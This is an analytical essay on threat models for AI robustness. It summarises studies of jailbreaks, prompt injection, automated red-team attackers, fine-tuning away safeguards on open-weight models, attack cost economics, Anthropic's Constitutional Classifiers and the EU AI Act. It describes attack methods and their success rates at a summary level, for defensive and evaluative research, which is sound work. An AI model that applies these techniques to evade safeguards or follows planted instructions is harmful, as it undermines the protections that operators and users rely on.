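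OpenAI set similar limits when it trained the automated attacker in Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *GPT-Red* (2026). The attacker may change a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It can't change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions for the agent. It is usually given the user's latest message and the content it will replace, and it may query the target a limited number of times. The paper calls this black-box access, but the attacker is often given the probabilities of the target's tokens too, so listing what the attacker has access to is again clearer than using a label. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules.

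In scenarios from the competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had. This weakens Rando and colleagues' claim that the strongest attacks on language models still tend to come from people. Limiting where the attacker can write, and checking actions instead of judging text, may have made the problem precise enough for automated search to work well.

### Access to the weights

All of these limits disappear if the attacker has the model's parameters, or weights, and can run a private copy, as in the malware example. The attacker can then switch off any external filter or change the model by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Rando and colleagues note that retraining an image classifier to give wrong answers would be a trivial attack, since anyone could do it. But an attacker of a language model wants information or help that the model can provide, and doesn't mind if the altered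 model gets worse at everything else.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A claim that an open model resists tampering therefore needs a limit on the fine-tuning, usually a number of training steps. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best result in tests by outside researchers is several hundred.

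Fine-tuning steps also vary in size. A hundred steps expose the model to 6,400 examples if each step uses 64, but only 400 if each uses four. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) therefore lists the number of different examples and the batch size next to the number of steps when it compares earlier tests. Unlike a cap on queries, a limit on fine-tuning is unenforceable once the weights are public, so it only measures how much work an attacker would have to do.

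## Can the attacker's effort serve as the budget?

Computer security specialists often rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to breach it. A 128-bit encryption key, for example, has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible values, and an attacker who guesses has to try half of them on average. Guessing the key is possible in principle, but no attacker has enough computing power to make that many guesses.

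*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks. A model jailbroken on the first attempt and one jailbroken on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, although the second took ten times as much effort. Unlike a limit on fluency, a limit on effort applies to any kind of prompt.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in FLOPs. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, and calculating gradients takes about another $4NL$. The total for an attack includes the FLOPs used for the target's replies, any gradients, any second model used to rewrite the prompts, and the model used to judge whether each attempt worked.

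The comparison covered three types of attack: ready-made templates, rewriting by another model, and a gradient-based search for tokens to add. A 250-token reply from a target with 7 billion parameters takes 3.5 trillion FLOPs. One step of the gradient-based attack takes the equivalent of 131 forward passes over about 100 tokens, or roughly 180 trillion FLOPs. Under a limit of ten queries, the reply and the step count the same, although the step takes about 50 times as much compute.

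For each limit $\lambda$ on the number of attempts, let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average computation per request, which stops growing for a request once the attack succeeds on it. Plotting $R$ against $\bar C$ gives a risk-compute curve. The computation needed for 50% success is

$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda): R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}.$$

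Suppose each attempt takes 10 TFLOPs, and an attacker with four requests succeeds on the first attempt for one request, on the second for another, on the fourth for a third, and never for the last. With a limit of one attempt per request, the risk is 25% and the average compute per request is 10 TFLOPs. With a limit of two, the risk is 50% and the average is 17.5 TFLOPs, which is $C_{@0.5}$.

The study tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. Each attack used at most ten queries per request, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

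On HarmBench, the gradient-based attack needed 20 TFLOPs to reach 50% success against the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 400 TFLOPs against the 7-billion-parameter model. For templates, the increase was only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. Most of the gradient-based attack's twentyfold increase arises because each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation. Some of it reflects greater resistance, since the attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

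Most of the 8.2 TFLOPs for templates must come from the judge, since even ten replies of 320 tokens from the smallest model take only 3.2 TFLOPs. A real attacker could read the replies instead of running a judge.

Further training sometimes reduced the compute needed to attack a model. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, released a version after each stage of training. Attacks using templates needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% success against the version trained on example answers, 40.9 after training on people's preferences, and 25.7 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Across these versions, the success rate after ten attempts rose from 50% to 67% and then 90%.

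### Which attacker?

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. These are the HarmBench results, with success rates after ten attempts.

| Attack type | Success, ordinary | Success, safety-trained | TFLOPs to 50%, ordinary | TFLOPs to 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
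| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The ordinary model resists the gradient-based attack better but the rewriting attack worse, and JailbreakBench gave the same two results. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which used attacks written in natural language and nothing like the odd strings of tokens that the gradient-based attack finds.

The safety-trained model is the easier target only for an attacker limited to gradients, and anyone with the parameters that gradients require can also run the other two attacks. Someone who can choose among the three would use templates to reach 50% success with the least effort, and would need slightly more effort against the safety-trained model. Someone who wanted the highest success rate would get 98% on the ordinary model and 83% on the safety-trained one. A longer gradient search could change this, because ten steps are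 very few for a gradient attack.

The success rates for rewriting are probably too high for both models, because the judge saw the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples, a request about pirated downloads had turned into one about sharing open-source software by the tenth attempt, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. The study also did not test attacks adapted to a particular defence, which might have taken less effort.

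### Giving the model more time to think

A defender can use computation too. Adversarial training uses it before release, but reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also use it on each reply. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, became more robust when they reasoned for longer, without being trained on the attacks.

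Longer reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker wrote to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

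More reasoning made little difference when another model rephrased requests for harmful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of computation. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a rephrased question often has an innocent reading and answering it may not break any rule. Altered images were another partial exception. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most reasoning Zaremba and colleagues tried reduced the attack success rate on one set of images only from 46% to 39%.

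Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused the successful prompts across levels, they worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. With only 20 successful prompts per level, the differences between neighbouring levels are weak evidence, but the overall trend towards more attempts at higher computation is fairly clear.

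Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made other attacks on it more effective. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Resistance to plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

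They then assumed that the attacker can see the reasoning, and counted any forbidden content there as a failure. Another model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p=0.0001$, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password is harmful wherever it appears, but an agent that mentions a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it may have done no harm.

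McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They tested three models that take images and text, using a gradient attack with a large ℓ∞ budget of 64/255. They added computation crudely, by repeating in the prompt a statement of the correct answer and an instruction to trust the text over the image. With five repetitions, the attack on a model without adversarial training needed 7.4 steps on average, up from 6.2. For a model with extensive adversarial training, the average rose from 25.4 steps to 63.2. In the example they show, the attack on this model succeeded by making a football look like a cube, so the budget was large enough to change the right answer.

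Extra reasoning can help models respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to notice. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through long documents. On average, 15 models responded safely at least 95% of the time when the documents contained the whole request, but only 40% to 60% of the time when they had to piece it together. More reasoning raised the refusal rate but did not eliminate unsafe replies.

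Against a strong attacker, more reasoning by the target model seems to help only a little. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker model trained to write prompt injections. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra switched from low to high reasoning effort, the attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell only from 48.4% to 43.6%, even though the researchers had not retrained the attacker for the new setting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a 2025 public competition to attack AI agents, found that reasoning had a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini.

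### Is a slower attack a sign of robustness?

In their 2018 study of gradient masking, Athalye and colleagues objected to counting an attacker's effort at all. They argued that if two defences are equally robust but an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, robustness "*has not increased*". They also thought it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to a few thousand steps. By this standard, the model that withstood 63 steps instead of 25 was no more robust.

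This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which ignores how long a harmful change takes to find. Effort is also unreliable in practice, because it can only be measured with the best attack anyone has tried, and a better one may be far quicker. For example, the attack that broke the random-resizing defence was close to one that the defence's designers had dismissed as infeasible. A cipher's work factor also assumes that nobody knows a better attack, but a cipher that takes $10^{38}$ guesses to break would still be secure against a method a million times as fast, whereas a defence with a tenfold margin would not.

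An attacker may also avoid the effort of searching on the target model by reusing attacks developed on a smaller one. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient-based attacks on a small model and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on only 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. (The small model is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the paper's results, but a different model in its description of the method.)

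In the 2025 competition, one participant's prompt had a slot for the harmful task, so anyone could reuse it by inserting a different task. It worked on 45% to 58% of all the tasks for three Gemini models. Attacks that broke the more robust models also tended to work on the others, so the effort spent on breaking a hard target can produce an attack that also works on many easier ones.

Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on them. On this view, a defender doesn't need perfect robustness, only a cost high enough to put off realistic attackers. If finding an attack costs $F$, each use costs $c$ and each use brings a gain of $G$, then $n$ uses are worthwhile when

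$$n(G-c)>F.$$

Suppose an expert charging $100 an hour needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, each use costs $1, and each use brings in $50. The attacker needs fifteen uses to make an overall profit. If the operator notices the jailbreak and blocks it after ten uses, the attacker loses money. If somebody posts the jailbreak online, $F$ is zero for everyone else and their first use is profitable.

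Athalye and colleagues are right about any claim that no permitted change causes an error. They are also right in practice when one success can do great harm, or when attackers can share what they find. Deterrence is more plausible against people who make a small profit on each of many attempts, such as spammers and fraudsters, particularly if they must repeat the effort for every use and the operator can close accounts and fix weaknesses quickly. A claim of deterrence has to account for the attacker's likely gain as well as the effort required, and *Risk Under Pressure* measures only the effort.

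### Operations, queries, money and hours

The amount of computation in that study is too small to deter any attacker. The largest finite figure for 50% success was 521 TFLOPs, which a chip performing 100 TFLOPs per second would finish in about five seconds. The slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. At a rental price of $2 an hour, each request would cost about 10 cents.

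FLOPs are useful for comparing automated attacks because they don't depend on the hardware or on how well the software is optimised. But they are a poor guide to what the attacker pays. When the target is a commercial model, it runs on the provider's machines, and the attacker pays the listed price or uses a free account. FLOPs also leave out any human thought that went into the attack.

Queries are easier to turn into a rule because an operator can count and limit them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers in a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. VentureBeat reports that in the earlier test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. But as with the malware filter, a query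 count leaves out any work the attacker does on a private copy, and an attacker with several accounts can get around the limit.

Money is the natural unit for weighing an attack's cost against its gain, but the cost in money is hard to measure. The 2025 competition paid $171,800 in prizes and produced over 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 per success. That figure isn't the true cost of an attack, because most of the 1.8 million attempts earned nothing and many participants may have taken part for interest or reputation. Still, it shows that a modest sum can buy a great many attacks.

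Expert hours account for skill and ingenuity, which the other measures miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

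In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours. According to Davies, some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The time also varied with the request, from five hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a model can therefore hide large differences between requests.

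These times also depend on the experts' skill and tools. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's team breaking through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Against another system, the team used a program that sent thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that took an expert seven hours in 2025 might now take mostly machine time, so an estimate in expert hours needs a date and a description of the tools used.

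## Why should the threat model come before the defence?

Drawing on their tests of deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues describe a threat model as the first step in making any system more secure. A developer can also build a defence first and then describe an attacker whom it stops. Either order produces both a defence and a threat model.

### Claims that nobody can refute

Suppose a company announces that its image filter is robust but doesn't say against whom. A critic gets a banned picture past the filter by repainting half of it, and the company replies that it meant robust to small changes. The critic then uses 10,000 queries to find a small change that works, and the company replies that no real attacker gets that many. The company can keep excluding attacks after they succeed, so no experiment could show its claim to be false.

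If "robust" instead means robust against everything, the critic can easily refute the claim by turning the whole image grey. The same change would defeat every other image defence, so it shows nothing about this one in particular. Carlini and colleagues conclude that without a threat model, claims about defences are often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. They regard the threat model as part of the defence.

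Developers also need a threat model to build a defence. Adversarial training searches a set of permitted changes for the worst one, and a certificate covers changes up to a stated distance, so both require the developer to specify which changes are permitted. A developer who doesn't choose a set will borrow one, often with a budget of 8/255 because earlier papers used it. The choice can affect which model they should build, because two models' robustness ranking can reverse when the norm changes.

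A developer who trains with a borrowed perturbation set and writes the real threat model later can easily fit the threat model to the results. For example, thermometer encoding seemed to keep 50% accuracy under attack until Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to it. Its designers could have kept claiming 50% by adding the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the encoding.

Some early papers assumed such an attacker, which they called "zero-knowledge". Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this case. Carlini and a co-author used it in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. They regret not making this explicit, and discourage others from citing their paper to justify the assumption.

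The same result can arise by chance, without intent. Suppose developers test a useless defence against 20 kinds of attacker. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a gain by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the developers then write a threat model that covers only an attacker for which the test showed a gain, the defence will appear to work.

A claim can be true even if the developer wrote its threat model after building the defence. A valid proof that no ℓ2 change below 0.5 alters a classifier's answer holds regardless of when someone chose the 0.5. But the order affects how much to trust results from attacks, because a developer who chooses the threat model late can pick the most flattering results. For both attacks and proofs, the order also affects whether the attacker in the claim resembles anyone the system will actually face.

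### An order for the work

According to Evtimov and colleagues, threat modelling often means working out who might want to abuse a system, what they are capable of, how they might do it and how serious the risk is. The answers show engineers where to put their effort. Operational constraints and pass marks should come next, because they rule out some defences before anyone spends time on them. The table applies this order to an invented online marketplace that checks photographs for banned weapons.

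| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. What to protect | Buyers should not see listings for banned weapons |
| 2. Who attacks, and why | Sellers, who make $300 on a sale |
| 3. What they can do, and at what cost | Use any photograph in which buyers can recognise the weapon; see only whether the listing appears; open a new account for $5 |
| 4. Operational constraints | An answer within two seconds; staff can review 500 listings a day |
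| 5. Pass marks | At most 0.2% of lawful listings blocked; a successful attack costs the seller more than $300 on average |
| 6. Defence | Whatever meets lines 4 and 5 at the lowest cost |
| 7. Test | Hired testers who know how the defence works and try to beat it |

No perturbation budget appears anywhere in the table, because these sellers have no reason to keep their changes small.

Suppose the marketplace's present classifier misses 5% of attempts, and the marketplace closes an account after three blocked listings. A seller then needs about seven accounts on average to get one weapon listed, which costs $35. Halving the classifier's error rate would raise this only to about $70. An identity check that costs $50 to get round would raise it to more than $350 with the classifier unchanged, and the defence would pass. A developer who had started with the classifier might never have considered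 the identity check. (The calculation assumes that attempts succeed independently. A seller who finds a photograph that works can use it again, so the marketplace would also have to block copies.)

Evtimov and colleagues arrived at similar measures for real systems. Attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the researchers suggest that a system should stop processing a user's inputs and returning answers after several bad inputs. In many of the systems they examined, attackers couldn't set the pixels directly and had to project an image or make a physical object, which takes equipment or specialist knowledge. When the input was video, a model's answers to such objects varied a lot from one frame to the next, so the researchers suggest treating inconsistent answers as a possible sign of attack.

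A team should set the pass mark before testing, for the same reason that it should set the threat model first. If it has already seen its defence block 91% of attacks, it will find it easy to decide that 90% was always enough.

### When is a less accurate model worth having?

*VanillaBench* compares a small loss of clean accuracy to an insurance premium. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark has 99.5% clean accuracy but presumably gets nothing right under attack. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. As Goodfellow suggested, a developer can weight the two kinds of accuracy by how often attackers are present.

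Suppose 100,000 images arrive and 100 of them are attacks. The robust model makes about 5,894 more errors than the ordinary one on the 99,900 unattacked images, but it classifies about 75 of the attacked images correctly, while the ordinary model gets all 100 wrong. The robust model is therefore the better choice only if a successful attack does more harm than about 78 ordinary errors.

In general, let $q$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, and let $c$ be the cost of a successful attack, counted in ordinary errors. The robust model is better when

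$$c>\frac{0.995-0.936}{0.7528-0}\times\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The first fraction is the clean accuracy given up divided by the robust accuracy gained, which is about 0.078.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | A successful attack must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.7 ordinary errors |
| 1 in 100 | 7.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 |

If every error is equally harmful, $c$ is 1 and the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. Few systems are likely to be attacked that often. But the harm an error does varies widely between uses. Mislabelling 78 holiday photographs hardly matters, whereas missing one weapon at a security scanner might do more harm than thousands of unnecessary bag searches.

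The exact robust accuracy doesn't affect the result much. Using the 73.10% from the later, stronger attack raises the result only from 78 to 81. The choice of ordinary model matters more. Many developers couldn't use the best one. With an ordinary model of 96% clean accuracy, the median of the benchmark's architecture-matched baselines, the result falls from 78 to 32.

A third model may also be a better choice than either the ordinary model or the most robust one. MixedNUTS has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy, and it loses less accuracy on ordinary images than the most robust model does. At one attack per thousand inputs, the ordinary model is best if a successful attack does less harm than about 60 ordinary errors. MixedNUTS is best if the harm equals that of about 60 to 290 errors, and the most robust model is best above that.

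All these figures assume that attackers know the model fully and stay within 8/255. If only one attack in ten stays within that budget, and both models fail on the rest, the robust model prevents a tenth as many errors and the 78 becomes 780. The robust model also prevents fewer errors if the attackers know too little to fool the ordinary model every time. A developer who hasn't worked out who the attackers are can't fill in $q$ or $c$, and doesn't know whether the 75.28% applies.

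### A defence with a stated threat

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how the threat model can come before the defence for a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop non-experts from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They argue that a non-expert would need detailed answers to most of the many questions that come up along the way, and that those answers would have to be reliable because a non-expert can't check them. The threat they name is therefore the universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field.

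This definition leaves out attackers who need only one answer. A rough calculation shows why that might be acceptable. The most successful tester in their trial got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker needed such an answer at each of ten steps and had an independent 60% chance each time, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind as an illustration, not an estimate. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker who fails can ask again.

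Besides robustness, they required the defence to be practical to run, with few wrongful refusals, modest extra computation and no long wait before a reply starts. It also had to be easy to adapt to new kinds of harm and new attacks.

The defence uses two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's reply as it appears and can cut it off. Their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, for example, the constitution allows explaining school chemistry but not helping someone buy restricted chemicals. Another language model writes thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, and developers train the classifiers on them.

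For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered rewards of up to $15,000. To pass, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten CBRN questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports met that standard. But the prototype they were attacking refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

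For the next version, the researchers set limits on wrongful refusals before they chose how sensitive the classifiers should be. One limit was that, on a collection of real conversations, the system could refuse at most half a percentage point more than an unguarded model. They then picked the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within the limits. The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more of Claude.ai's traffic than the unguarded model and took 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

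The two results come from different systems. People attacked the prototype for thousands of hours, while the practical version faced only automated attacks and covered only chemical weapons. A system built with the improved method and the original, broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. So the 2025 paper shows that each requirement could be met, but gives weaker evidence that one system could meet them all.

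*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same threat model and concentrates on reducing the defence's overhead. Its production system first runs a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already calculated while writing its reply, so the probe needs almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. The table compares this system with the previous generation and two intermediate designs. In the table, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

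| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is the clearest improvement. The production system adds less than 1%, whereas the previous generation added about 24%, assuming it added as much as the 2025 version.

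The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. But their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, only about one and a half times as high, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the production system does. All of these rates are low in absolute terms. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 conversations in a million, some perhaps rightly, while the prototype would have refused 440,000.

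Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours of testing. The count of serious weaknesses is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The result also depends on who does the testing. Testers in the same reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one after substantial effort.

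Developers update the defence by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining. Sharma and colleagues did this when they narrowed their focus from all CBRN weapons to chemical weapons. The 2026 probes were later trained on the same kind of generated data, so a change in the rules can carry over to a new type of classifier.

Because the threat and the standard of success are public, outsiders can say what would refute the claim. A jailbreak that got detailed answers to nearly every question would refute it, while one that extracted a single answer about chemical weapons would be worrying but not enough.

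### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the robustness of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide on university admissions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

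The EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from researchers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act's robustness requirement covers accidental errors and faults. Resistance to deliberate attacks comes under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5, which explicitly mentions adversarial examples. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers.

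Article 15 does not specify a norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. It requires protection against attacks to be appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks". According to Nolte and colleagues, what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the law accepts that some risk will remain. They also point out that researchers often measure robustness by how far accuracy falls under attack, so a provider's choice of accuracy measure can make a system look more robust. They want technical standards to specify how to choose that measure.

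A provider can't work out which defences are appropriate to the risks without first asking who might attack and what they could do. So the Act in effect requires providers to assess threats before choosing a defence, though it doesn't prescribe a method.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them shortly before that date. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in education or employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

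The amendments leave the wording of Article 15 alone but limit its reach in several ways:

- Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.
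- The Commission can limit the requirements for a product if other EU law on that product protects people at least as well.

The delay in technical standards was one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows an approved standard can presume that its system complies, so in practice the standards may determine what "appropriate" means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management, as published and the others as still in development.

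### Objections

Carlini and colleagues hold that a claim that a defence works needs a threat model, even when its motive has nothing to do with security, because otherwise no experiment could contradict it. The attacker can be imaginary, as when researchers compare models with people. Researchers who study adversarial examples out of curiosity, without claiming that a defence works, don't need a threat model first. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, discovered adversarial examples while trying to understand image networks, and it would have been absurd to demand one from them.

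Researchers can also try a defence on any attack that seems interesting before they define the threat model. They would then write down the attacker and the pass mark before running a new test, which is the one that counts as evidence. Researchers already do something similar when they keep test images out of training.

A more serious worry is that fixing a threat model early will narrow a field. This happened with the papers Gilmer and colleagues criticised, which proposed defences against small changes. Evtimov and colleagues add that a benchmark score measures robustness only against an attacker whose abilities never change, and leaves out much of what real attackers can do. They cite an attack that made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane by projecting images of road signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around the road.

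Many of those papers did fix the threat model first, by copying it, so fixing it early is clearly not enough. It also has to be based on the system that needs protecting. But if every developer starts from a different system, nobody can compare their results as they can on RobustBench. The best compromise is probably to keep a few shared threat models for comparing methods and to write a specific one before deploying any system. Researchers would then have to stop citing success on the shared models as evidence that a particular system is secure.

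Attackers also change, as Evtimov and colleagues emphasise. A threat model written in 2024 may not describe any attacker active in 2026, and no threat model lists attacks that nobody has foreseen. This is a reason to date and revise threat models, and to make ease of updating a requirement from the start, as Sharma and colleagues did. A written threat model also makes it easier to tell what went wrong after a successful attack. The defence failed if the attack was within the threat model; otherwise it may still work as claimed, and the developers need to extend the threat model and test again.

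Revising the threat model gives developers another chance to fit it to the defence. Adding a newly discovered attacker makes the next robustness claim harder to meet, while removing one who has just succeeded makes it easier. Developers can have honest reasons to remove an attacker, for example if the operator has closed the route the attack used. Even so, the earlier claim remains refuted, and the new one covers fewer attackers.
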